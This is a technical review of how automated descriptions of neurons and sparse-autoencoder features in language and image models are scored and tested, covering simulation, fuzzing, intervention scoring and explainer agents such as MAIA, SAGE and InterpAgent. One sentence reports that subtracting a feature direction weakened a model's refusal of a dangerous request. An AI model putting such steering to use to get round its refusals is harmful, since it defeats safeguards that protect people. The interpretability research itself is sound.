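They chose four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) that cover about 27% of OpenAI's descriptions, and built tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. In each task they patched a growing share of the neurons in a layer, starting with the highest-scoring neurons whose descriptions matched the concept. For comparison, they also patched random neurons, and neurons that activated strongly on the relevant words and weakly on the others.

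The neurons with matching descriptions did about as well as random ones on every task except numbers, and even there the neurons chosen by their activations did far better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the causal effect. No single neuron's activation could change the answer in the expected way on any task.

That last finding is weak evidence against the descriptions, because many of the 6,400 neurons in a layer may jointly encode the year. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because it shows that the layer contained groups of neurons with strong effects, which the descriptions did not identify. However, the neurons chosen by activation had an advantage, because the researchers selected them using the test inputs.

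### Texts written to fit

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) made new text part of the score in a method called SASC, short for "summarize and score". As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the program finds short word sequences that strongly activate a unit, and a language model summarises what they have in common. The model then writes new text to fit the summary. If f is the unit's activation and σ its standard deviation, the score is

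[average f(text written to fit) − average f(unrelated text)] / σ

For example, if the averages are 2.0 and 0.4 and σ is 0.8, the score is 2. SASC's score is in standard deviations, so researchers can compare units with very different ranges of activation. The method also works for anything that turns text into a number, including the response of one small region of a person's brain to language.

To test SASC, Singh and colleagues built artificial units with known meanings, such as "related to math" or "contains sarcasm". SASC recovered the meaning in 88% of cases, and in about 67% when they added a lot of noise or restricted the texts it could draw on. Those texts came from the same dataset as the meanings, which Atkinson and Feucht suspect made the task easier.

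This score is weak because the unrelated text in practice came from a large general collection, which differs from text about rivers in many ways. A unit that responds to any place name could get a high score for "names of rivers", because the unrelated text contains few place names. Sentences about mountains and cities would be a harder test. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) apply this idea by looking for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. A description that also covers these sentences is too broad.

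### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues wanted scoring methods that use little enough compute to run on millions of features. In detection, a scorer model reads a description and several texts and picks out the texts that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer model reads texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens match the description. For example, given the description "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", the scorer should accept a text with "tight end" marked and reject a text about a coach with "about" marked.

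The evaluation used 100 texts that activate each feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't. The table gives the estimated cost of each scoring method with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer model, based on 100 texts per feature. It also includes embedding scoring, a cheaper option that uses a small separate model to compare the description with each text. The last column gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and people's ratings of 81 descriptions.

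| Score | Cost for 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

Comparing a description's results in detection and fuzzing can show what the description gets wrong. A description that names the right token but not the context required for the feature to activate can do well in fuzzing and worse in detection. Describing the "don't stop" feature as "stop" would be a typical example.

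Both scores use texts from a collection with known activations, and fuzzing changes only the marks, so neither involves running the subject model on new text. If rivers and water always occur together in the collection, neither score can separate the description "rivers" from "water". Separating them requires running the model on a new sentence, for example one about a dry riverbed.

### What the unit does to the output

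A description can pass all of these tests and still tell us nothing about the unit's effect on the answer. OpenAI proposed a test of this called ablation scoring. It replaces a neuron's activations with the simulated ones during a run and measures how much the model's predictions change. If D_sim is that change, averaged over texts, and D_mean is the change when the neuron is held at its average activation, then

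ablation score = 1 − D_sim / D_mean

An ablation score of 1 means the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 means they are no better than a constant. OpenAI mostly used correlation instead, because it takes much less compute and seemed a reasonable substitute. Even with a perfect ablation score, a reader would know only that the description captures the neuron's activations well enough to preserve its effect on the output, not what that effect is.

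Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring starts from the output. The subject model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer model then measures how probable the description z is after each continuation:

S = average of [log p(z | text with the feature amplified) − log p(z | normal text)]

If amplifying the feature makes the description twice as probable on average, S is log 2, or about 0.69. A very strong intervention can make almost any feature look easy to describe by forcing the model to repeat one word. The researchers therefore compare features only at equal strengths, measured by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities.

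In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One feature made the model produce words associated with reputation, although no simple description fitted the texts that activated it. Filtering features by fuzzing score alone might discard some of those whose effects are easiest to describe.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the subject model continued three open-ended prompts with the feature amplified at four strengths. A judge model read these 12 texts, along with two sets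 produced by amplifying other features, and had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

One study compared descriptions based on top-activating examples with two kinds based on the model's output. The first uses the tokens that score highest when the model's final matrix converts the feature's direction into vocabulary scores, which takes a single matrix multiplication. The second uses the tokens whose scores change most when the feature is amplified on 32 random prompts.

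Descriptions from top examples usually did better on the input test, and those from output tokens did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. For most types of feature, combining all the sources did better on both tests than any method alone. In Gemma-2 the improvement over the best single method was 6% to 10%. One exception was in Llama neurons, where the best method on the input test was one that generated several descriptions and kept the one with the best simulation score. The input test measures something close to that score.

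Among 100 features whose descriptions passed both tests, 41 had similar input and output descriptions. In 23, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, as with the business feature that promotes "war". In another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in the remaining 13 the two had no clear connection.

The input test is lenient because a description passes if its sentences raise the average activation even slightly. The description "trout in mountain rivers" would pass for a unit that responds to all rivers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may be too simple and that the output test is noisy. The difference between the two kinds of description is still convincing, because it appeared across several models and thousands of features.

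Some methods turn an activation into a sentence and then try to rebuild the activation from that sentence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that accurate rebuilding shows only that the sentence identifies the activation. Testing whether the sentence correctly describes the activation's role in the output requires changing the activation and measuring the model's response.

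### Can a score ignore the description?

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the many ways researchers score descriptions and finds that most automated scores are still correlational. It recommends more intervention tests and a shared benchmark of units with agreed descriptions.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text collection, the sampling of examples, the explainer model and the prompt wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the sparse autoencoder's design did, although researchers often use the scores to compare designs.

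Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more basic flaw by testing simple rules that ignore the description. In fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, the number of marked tokens often revealed whether a text activated the feature. The program marked only the most strongly activating tokens in activating texts, an average of 1.9 per text. In non-activating texts, it marked as many tokens as were active, even weakly, in a typical activating text, an average of 3.6. For one feature, every activating text had one mark and every non-activating text had two, so counting marks classified all 25 texts correctly.

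On 500 GPT-2 features, a rule given the number of marks in the non-activating texts reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the descriptions. On another 500 features, a version of the rule that inferred this number from the unlabelled texts reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

OpenAI's scoring texts had a similar weakness. On 400 neurons, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. Predicting 1 for every token in the five top-activating texts and 0 everywhere else gave 0.227. GPT-4 wasn't given the information about which texts those were, but the result shows that a simulation can score well by distinguishing the top texts from the random ones, without locating the right tokens.

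Despite these flaws, the scorer models seem to have used the descriptions. When Chen made the number of marks uninformative, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, while the accuracy of a Llama model used for the stored scores changed by only 0.001. On newly cut texts without the position cues, activations simulated by Jev, a commercial model, had an average correlation with the real ones of 0.331 when it was given the right descriptions and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019.

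Chen recommends publishing every score alongside the best result from a rule that ignores the description. A fuzzing accuracy of 0.84 means little by itself if such a rule reaches 0.97 by counting marks. Chen did not find that published rankings of features or autoencoders were wrong.

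## Agents that design their own test inputs

Most of the tests described so far follow a fixed script. An agent is a language model that can instead run programs, read the results and choose what to run next. It can propose a description of a unit, write an input on which the description might fail, measure the unit's activation and revise the description. Researchers first built such agents to study image networks, and then built them to study language models.

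### MAIA and its tools

Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, introduced MAIA, which runs on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images. MAIA receives a question, such as what a given unit responds to, and works on it by writing short Python programs. These can call a function that returns the unit's activation on any image, with a copy of the image that darkens everything except the regions that activated the unit most. They can also call several tools:

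- A search tool finds the 15 photographs with the highest activations in ImageNet, a standard image collection.
- Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes new pictures from written prompts.
- InstructPix2Pix, an image editor, changes one thing in a picture and leaves the rest roughly as it was.
- A separate copy of GPT-4V describes images or summarises what they have in common. It has no access to MAIA's hypotheses, as a precaution against confirmation bias.
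- A log stores results for later experiments.

One of the paper's examples tests bow ties on a pet and on a child. The investigation below builds on that idea, but its activation values are invented.

1. MAIA retrieves the top 15 photographs. Most show men in suits, with the area around the neck highlighted. The unit could be responding to bow ties, collars or formal clothes.
2. It generates a man in a suit with a bow tie (activation 9.0), the same with a long tie (1.2), and a man with an open collar (0.8). This counts against collars and formal clothes.
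3. It generates a bow tie on a child (8.7) and on a dog (8.1), so the unit doesn't need an adult or even a person. A gift box with a ribbon gives 6.5, which suggests that "bow ties" is too narrow.
4. It edits the picture of the dog, replacing the bow tie with a plain collar, and the activation falls from 8.1 to 0.9.
5. It writes a description of the unit's behaviour and a short label, "bows".

The fourth step is an occlusion experiment with a plausible replacement value. The leave-one-out score for the bow tie is 8.1 − 0.9 = 7.2. MAIA is instructed to ask for replacements, never removals, because the editor often fails to remove things.

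### MAIA against MILAN and human experts

Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN, an earlier system that describes a unit in a single pass from the images that activate it most. They used 100 units from each of three image networks. Eight interpretability researchers also described a quarter of the units, using MAIA's tools and writing their own programs. These researchers needed a median of seven interactions per unit, and as many as 39 for the hardest.

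To score the descriptions, GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven images that should activate the unit if a given description is correct and seven that should not, for a total of 42 prompts per unit. Another copy of GPT-4 picked the seven prompts that best fit each description and the seven that fit it least. The table gives the unit's average activation on the best-fitting images minus its average on the worst-fitting ones, for some of the layers tested.

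| Units | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, first layer | 3.85 | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| ResNet-152, third block | 0.56 | 0.58 | 2.01 |
| ResNet-152, last block | 3.37 | 5.36 | 5.90 |
| DINO, layer 9 | 4.65 | 7.12 | 9.70 |
| CLIP, last block | 2.26 | 3.51 | 3.63 |

Experiments helped most in the later layers, where units respond to objects and scenes. In the first layer of ResNet-152, MAIA did no better than MILAN. The experts did about as well as MAIA on CLIP and better than MAIA in the rest of the table, though they described at most ten units per row.

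Nobody knows the correct description of a real unit, so the researchers also built 85 artificial units from an object detector. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. People who saw the true description preferred MAIA's answer to MILAN's 73% of the time and to an expert's 53% of the time.

MAIA's judgements were also useful beyond describing units. Shaham and colleagues trained a network on pictures of four dog breeds, each of which tended to appear against a particular background, then tested it with the backgrounds switched. MAIA examined 50 units from the last layer and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A new classifier using only those 22 units reached 83.7% accuracy on the switched pictures, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for 22 units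 chosen by a standard statistical method from the same data. The statistical method reached 86.5% when given pictures with balanced backgrounds, which MAIA did not have.

The paper also describes two kinds of failure. First, the image tools sometimes draw the wrong thing, especially when the request is unusual, such as replacing a person with a vase. Replacing Stable Diffusion with the newer DALL-E 3 improved the results on two of the three networks. The second failure is confirmation bias. In one case, MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated a unit more strongly than any of the photographs, then stopped testing and gave an overly specific description. Testing another picture, this time without water, could have exposed the error.

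*AnyBottle* (2026) applies MAIA to the SAE features of image models, with instructions short enough for smaller models and a limit of 25 rounds.

### SAIA: testing the conclusion again

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, which gives an agent a reason to continue when it would otherwise stop too early. SAIA studies a whole classifier's score for an object instead of a single unit, but the same procedure would work for a unit.

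SAIA experiments much as MAIA does until it reaches a conclusion, for example that a network detects teddy bears more readily in educational settings. A separate language model then writes two sets of image prompts, one for teddy bears in educational settings and one for teddy bears elsewhere. If the network's scores on the two sets are too close, SAIA receives the images and scores and starts another round of experiments. In this case, the highest scores came from pictures of a child playing with the bear, so SAIA revised its conclusion. It can run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

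The researchers tested SAIA on 130 artificial detectors with known biases of 18 kinds. Each combines an ordinary object detector O with a check for some attribute, such as a beach in the background:

score(x) = O(x) if the attribute is present, and (1 − α) · O(x) if it is absent

With α = 0.9, a bird away from the beach keeps only a tenth of its score. (The paper calls α itself the multiplier, but also says that a higher α means a stronger bias, which fits 1 − α.)

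SAIA's explanations predicted the detectors' scores better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and underlying model. They were also better than the best of ten independent runs of that agent, so the gain did not come only from more attempts. SAIA's advantage was smaller when a language model compared the explanations with the true bias, preferring SAIA's in about 60% of cases. SAIA did worse on biases that contradict stereotypes, such as an apron detector that prefers men, probably because its underlying model is less likely to propose them.

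Ten further detectors had two biases each. Five needed both attributes to be present, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both in 80% of cases. The other five needed only one of the two, and SAIA found both in 20% of cases. The MAIA-style agent never found both in either group.

The either-attribute detectors are hard for the same reason as the either-word unit in the section on interactions. Suppose a detector responds to benches that are either wooden or on a beach, and SAIA concludes that it responds only to wooden ones. Wooden benches score high and metal benches in a park score low, so both results fit the conclusion. SAIA would have to test a non-wooden bench on a beach, such as a metal one, to find the mistake, and it has no particular reason to generate one.

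### From pictures to sentences

The same loop works for language models, and most of MAIA's tools have a simpler counterpart in text.

| Purpose | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting evidence | Photographs with the highest activations | Texts with the highest activations |
| New input | A picture from an image generator | A sentence that the agent writes itself |
| Controlled change | An edit by a second image model | A different word in the same sentence |
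| Location of the response | A highlighted region | The activation at each token |

With a language model, the agent changes a word instead of editing an image, which is more exact. An image editor that changes a bow tie may also alter the lighting or the background, but a program can confirm that two sentences differ in only one word. The agent also doesn't need a second model to make the change. The usual problems with choosing replacement values still apply.

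### SAGE: four explanations, tested one sentence at a time

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent of this kind for SAE features. GPT-5 fills all the roles, under different instructions:

1. An explainer reads the ten texts with the highest activations on Neuronpedia and writes four possible explanations. Its instructions ask for specific claims, at least one of them about what should not activate the feature.
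2. For each explanation, a designer writes a test sentence.
3. The subject model processes the sentence, and the program records the feature's activation.
4. An analyser compares the activation with the prediction and decides what to do with the explanation.
5. The loop continues until SAGE has accepted or rejected every explanation or has used up its turns. A reviewer then looks for gaps, can ask for more tests, and combines the accepted explanations into a final description.

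In step 4, SAGE makes one of four decisions. It accepts an explanation when the activation is as strong as predicted, and rejects it when repeated tests fail. If the activation partly matches, SAGE refines the explanation by rewriting it and writing a new test. If the result contradicts the prediction, the decision is "refute", but SAGE keeps the explanation and tries a different sentence to find out why.

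Neuronpedia describes one feature in layer 23 of Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", and the activation was zero both times. Its final description limits the feature to "can't". Someone reading top examples that contained "can't" could easily choose the broader label, because all of those examples would fit it.

Another feature, in Gemma-2-2B, responds to locks in computer code, which programmers use to stop two processes from changing the same data at once. SAGE tested the feature on the sentence "He turned the lock on the door", and it stayed inactive. A third feature activates on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but not on "Amsterdam" or "hamster", although all five words contain the letters "mst".

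### What SAGE's scores measure

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method, which also used GPT-5, on four layers in each of three models. They used two scores. For generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the description alone, and the score is the share of sentences whose highest activation exceeds half the maximum in the feature's top ten examples. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score like OpenAI's, measured on texts that the explainer had not read. The table gives some of the results and the average over all twelve layers.

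| Model and layer | Generative: Neuronpedia | Generative: SAGE | Predictive: Neuronpedia | Predictive: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b, 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

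SAGE nearly doubled generative accuracy on average but raised predictive accuracy only slightly, with near-ties in several layers. One reason is that narrow descriptions can score well on generative accuracy. If a feature responded to both "can't" and "cannot", the description "can't" would still get a perfect score, because every sentence with "can't" would activate the feature. Predictive accuracy, on which the methods were close, can reveal what a description leaves out. SAGE's descriptions have also already passed a version of the generative test, because its loop repeats much the same measurement.

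The sample was only ten features per layer. If half the features scored near 1 and half near 0, the average of ten would have a standard error of about 0.16. A difference of 0.02 is therefore too small to distinguish from noise, but the jump from 0.12 to 0.67 is hard to attribute to chance. The improvement in generative accuracy also appeared in all twelve layers.

Starting with more explanations made little difference to predictive accuracy, which was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen. The paper lists ten as the default, although its description of the main experiments gives four.

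Han and colleagues call generative accuracy a test of "causal validity". It is causal only in the input-to-unit sense.

### InterpAgent: finding the feature first

SAGE requires a researcher to specify which feature to study. But a researcher is more likely to start with a topic, such as Spanish or dangerous chemicals, and an SAE with at least 16,000 features per layer. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses one agent, FeatureFinder, to search for candidate features and another, FeatureExplainer, to test descriptions of them.

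FeatureFinder's search is mostly statistics:

1. It runs prompts from several groups, such as different languages, and reduces each feature's activations to one number per prompt.
2. It rescales these numbers and takes logarithms, because a few activations are far larger than the rest.
3. It clusters prompts that produce similar patterns of activation.
4. For each feature and group, it uses a rank test to check whether activations inside the group tend to be higher than those outside. It applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and also requires a minimum effect size.
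5. A language model screens the remaining candidates for relevance.

The last step, screening, removes almost all the candidates the statistics produce. It kept 6 of 3,394 for Semitic languages and 30 of 753 for Germanic languages. The method is the paired-prompt scan described earlier, but with much looser pairs. Arabic and Japanese prompts differ in script, vocabulary and word order, so thousands of features can pass a strict test without any of them being specifically about Arabic.

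The clustering step also depends heavily on the data. With 500 prompts in each of 20 languages, the clusters scored 0.315 for agreement with the true languages, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 200 prompts in each of 17 languages, the default settings produced 271 clusters and a score of 0.024.

FeatureFinder gave a clearer result on a small model trained on Python code. Researchers had already traced by hand how this model closes quotation marks and identified four important neurons in its first layer. FeatureFinder compared prompts from 16 categories of Python syntax and found two of the four, one for double quotes and one for single quotes. The search took under two minutes, while a researcher would need about a day. One of the neurons it missed activates on both kinds of quotation mark, so comparing one kind with the other could not reveal it. Like patching, the search can find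 only units whose activations differ between the groups of prompts the experimenter chose.

### FeatureExplainer: twelve positives and twelve controls

FeatureExplainer starts from one or more descriptions. For each one it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not, then measures the activations. It calculates seven scores. Two of them come directly from the activations: a significance test and Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. The others include versions of detection and fuzzing, the similarity between the description and the texts, and ratings by a language model. It ranks the competing descriptions on each score and averages the ranks:

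r̄(h) = (1/7) Σ_m r_m(h)

Here r_m(h) is the rank of description h on score m, and lower is better. The agent then looks at the weakest scores, writes a revised description and repeats the process. If two descriptions with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

For one feature in the first layer of a Gemma-2 model, the original description left out that the texts that activated it were in French. The table gives shortened descriptions.

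| Description | Average rank | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision: informal French about technology and online communication | 1.92 | 2.53 |
| First revision: colloquial French about technology and troubleshooting | 2.28 | 2.24 |
| Fourth revision: informal French about technology | 3.21 | 1.39 |
| Third revision: informal French about technology and troubleshooting | 3.50 | −0.72 |
| Original: knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology | 4.07 | 0.00 |

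The revisions correctly add French, but the scores are very noisy. The first and third revisions mean almost the same thing, yet one has a d of 2.24 and the other −0.72. The negative value means that the controls activated the feature more than the predicted positives did. The difference probably comes from the texts that the agent wrote. With only 24 texts per description, a poor set of examples can make a good description fail.

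Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also used steering to test how a few features affect the output. Amplifying a feature for Spanish made Gemma-2-2B continue "Hello, my name is" with "Carlos" and a university in Costa Rica instead of "Michael" and one in Iowa. Subtracting a direction that FeatureFinder had found with prompts about explosives weakened the model's refusal of a dangerous request, but not its refusal of an unrelated illicit request. These are single examples at a steering strength of 50, so they are weak evidence about the model's normal behaviour.

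### One baseline against four revisions

The main evidence for FeatureExplainer is how often a revised description ranked above the original. In each case, the same language model wrote both.

| Language model | Features | Original ranked first | A revision ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

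Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently beats the original description, but each feature had one original description and up to four revisions. If five descriptions were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. With Gemini, a revision came first almost exactly that often. With Claude, a revision came first for 50 of 60 features, where chance would give 48. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first nearly twice as often as chance would predict, which suggests that the typical revision made the description worse.

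The 80% figure assumes that the five descriptions' scores are independent. If the four revisions of a feature's description always scored alike, a revision would score best by chance only 50% of the time, and 79% would be a real improvement. The French feature suggests that near-identical revisions can score very differently, so the right comparison is probably closer to 80%, but one feature isn't enough evidence to be sure. The chance figure would also be lower for features with fewer than four revisions, at 75% for three and 67% for two.

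A fairer test would compare the original description with only the final revision, on new texts, or give the one-shot method five attempts too and keep the best. The published results include neither comparison, so it is unclear whether the loop improves descriptions on average. They do show that it can correct particular errors, such as the missing French. The three language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may revise better.

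### Training the explainer instead

Testing each feature separately takes time. On 26 features with GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent took 13 calls to the language model and 176 seconds per feature, compared with one call and 7 seconds for a one-shot description. Each feature cost $0.006, but testing all 16,384 features of a single SAE one after another would take about 33 days.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use activation measurements to train the explainer model, so that it can later describe a feature without running any tests. Their explainer does not read example texts. It receives the feature's decoder direction v, inserted into its own residual stream at a placeholder token:

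h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) · v

The factor in front of v gives the inserted vector the same length as the internal state h. The vector has to fit, so the explainer is a version of the subject model itself. Training has three steps:

1. The explainer learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's descriptions of 10,000 to 40,000 features.
2. It writes six descriptions of each feature in a further set. Another language model writes four texts for each description, and the description's score is the highest activation on any of them. The program pairs the best description with one that scored clearly lower.
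3. The explainer learns to prefer the better description in each pair. He and colleagues then repeat the second and third steps with the improved explainer.

The third step uses direct preference optimization, a standard training method that minimises

−log σ( β · [ log π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) − log π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, y_w and y_l are the better and worse descriptions, π is the probability the explainer gives to a description, and π_ref is the probability it gave before this round of training. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the better description relative to the worse one. The constant β controls how far the explainer may move from its earlier behaviour.

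For one feature, the first step of training produced a description about naval ships and their specifications, and none of the sentences written from it strongly activated the feature. After two rounds of feedback, the description was about the building, commissioning and cancellation of ships, particularly Royal Navy ships, and every sentence written from it strongly activated the feature.

He and colleagues tested the explainers on 300 new features from each of six layers, using SAGE's generative accuracy. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Neuronpedia's default descriptions scored 21%, its descriptions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40%, and SAEExplainer scored 46%. Across the six layers, SAEExplainer beat the best alternative by 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points. It also usually did best on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input and output tests, though not in every layer. This test is much larger than SAGE's,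 but the paper doesn't compare SAEExplainer with SAGE.

For the smaller models, training takes about ten hours on one GPU, including the activation measurements, and describing each feature afterwards is quick. But SAEExplainer produces no evidence for any particular description, so a researcher who doubts one has to run the tests afterwards. SAGE and InterpAgent keep a record of the sentences they tried, so a reader can see that "won't" failed.

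The training score is also biased because it uses only texts that should activate the feature, with no controls, and takes the highest activation among them. A description of one strong trigger can therefore score higher than a more complete description whose texts activate the feature less. The results suggest that this happens. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidate descriptions per feature from two to ten, generative accuracy rose, but the descriptions became worse at predicting the feature's effect on the model's output. The researchers attribute this to a trade-off between high activation and broad meaning.

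In one of SAEExplainer's success stories, GPT-5 had described a feature in Llama 3.1 8B as verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence written from that description did not activate it at all. SAEExplainer described the feature as film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence listing three such titles gave an activation of 12.44, more than four times the highest value on Neuronpedia. Because that sentence contains both film titles and the word "hates", it is still unclear which of them activates the feature. Testing "She hates Mondays" and a list of films without the word would help to separate the two.

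## How reliable the automated investigators are

Researchers can grade an agent's description of a unit only if they already know the correct one, and trained networks don't come with correct descriptions. The main tests therefore rely on substitute answers, which have flaws.

### Functions with known answers

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on over 2,000 small functions written to imitate parts of a network, instead of on real networks. An agent could run a function on any input it chose and then had to describe what the function does. About half the functions work on numbers and most of the others on strings of letters. Some imitate a single unit by having a language model score how closely a given word relates to a secret topic, such as road transport. Others look up facts, such as a country's capital, and may have an exception, for example returning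 "undefined" for every country in South America.

The best agent, which ran on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often found the general rule but missed a local exception, and the scoring was lenient about such misses. For each fact function, a second model used the description to answer ten questions. Only two concerned the exception, so the model could still answer the other eight correctly if the description left it out.

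The table gives GPT-4's success rates on topics and facts. In the middle column, GPT-4 ran no experiments and only read the function's outputs on ten given words, two of them related to the function.

| Type of function | Agent alone | Given words only | Agent starting from the given words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Facts | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

On functions that respond to a topic, the agent alone did much worse than a single pass over well-chosen words. It often started with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders or *The New York Times*. SAGE and MAIA avoid most of this problem by starting from top-activating examples. But Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report a related weakness in InterpAgent, which is that language models generally write less informative tests for features that are abstract or depend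 on context.

GPT-4 also misread its own results. It ran one numeric function on every whole number from −50 to 50. The output stayed near 9.7 until the input reached about 4, then fell to 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. GPT-4 wrote that the fall happens between −6 and 0. Much stronger models now run such agents, but this kind of mistake appears again in the 2026 tests.

### Crowd workers check MAIA

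MAIA did well in its developers' own evaluation, but a later comparison by another group was less favourable. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid crowd workers to check descriptions of 100 neurons from each of two image networks. The workers marked which images contained the described concept, whereas earlier studies had mostly asked people whether a description fitted the images that activated a neuron most. Each description's score was the estimated correlation, across the whole image collection, between the workers' marks and the neuron's activation.

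Most concepts are rare, so a random sample of 90 images might not contain a single example. The researchers therefore favoured images that a vision model called SigLIP and the neuron's activation both marked as likely matches, and reweighted the results to correct for this. They also had to allow for mistakes, because workers were wrong about 13% of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of images and two workers both say that an image contains it. The probability that they are right is

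(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

so even two matching votes are weak evidence for a rare concept. With these methods, checking one description cost $0.72. Labelling the full collection would have cost about $600.

The table gives the average correlations when the calculation assumes the same 1% starting probability for every image.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|
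| Linear Explanations, one concept per neuron | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 |

MAIA came last on one network and third on the other. It was also expensive, costing about $65 to describe 100 neurons in ResNet-50 and $116 in ViT-B-16, even with GPT-4o, which costs less than the model MAIA originally used. These totals include retries for roughly 10 and 20 neurons, respectively, for which the first attempt produced no description.

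Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two causes. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which both use language models, focus on the strongest activations, so their descriptions are often too specific to fit the weaker ones. The quality of their descriptions also varies more from neuron to neuron. Linear Explanations chooses from a fixed list of concepts but fits the whole range of activations.

Two of the researchers behind the study developed Linear Explanations, and the winning version learned its concepts from SigLIP, the model that helped to choose the images. This could have favoured it. On ViT-B-16, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is also about the size of the statistical uncertainty. MAIA's weak result is harder to attribute to bias or chance, but it may not hold for SAE features. The researchers expect methods based on language models to do better on these features, because a feature with one clear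 meaning is easier to describe from its strongest examples.

### Finding one feature among 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the opposite task. An agent receives a concept, such as "cat" or "tax filing language", and has to find the SAE feature that best represents it. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, three of which appear at two layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT. Each layer's autoencoder has 131,072 features.

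The agent writes up to 64 texts at a time. It can retrieve the features that activate most strongly on them, or measure candidate features it has already identified. It can repeat this for up to an hour before submitting one feature. Tan and colleagues compare that feature with a reference, which they call the expert feature. Some references come from Neuronpedia's public presets for steering, and the researchers selected the others by testing features on texts with and without the concept.

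For each task, the evaluation uses 20 texts that the agent never sees. Eight express the concept, eight are hard controls and four are unrelated. For Portuguese, the hard controls include Spanish and Italian sentences, and English sentences about Portuguese. A feature's activation on a text is the average of its three highest token activations, so one stray word has less influence. Each submission gets three scores.

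The rank score measures how prominent the feature is among all the features in the autoencoder:

Rank = 100 × 2r_exp / (r_f + r_exp)

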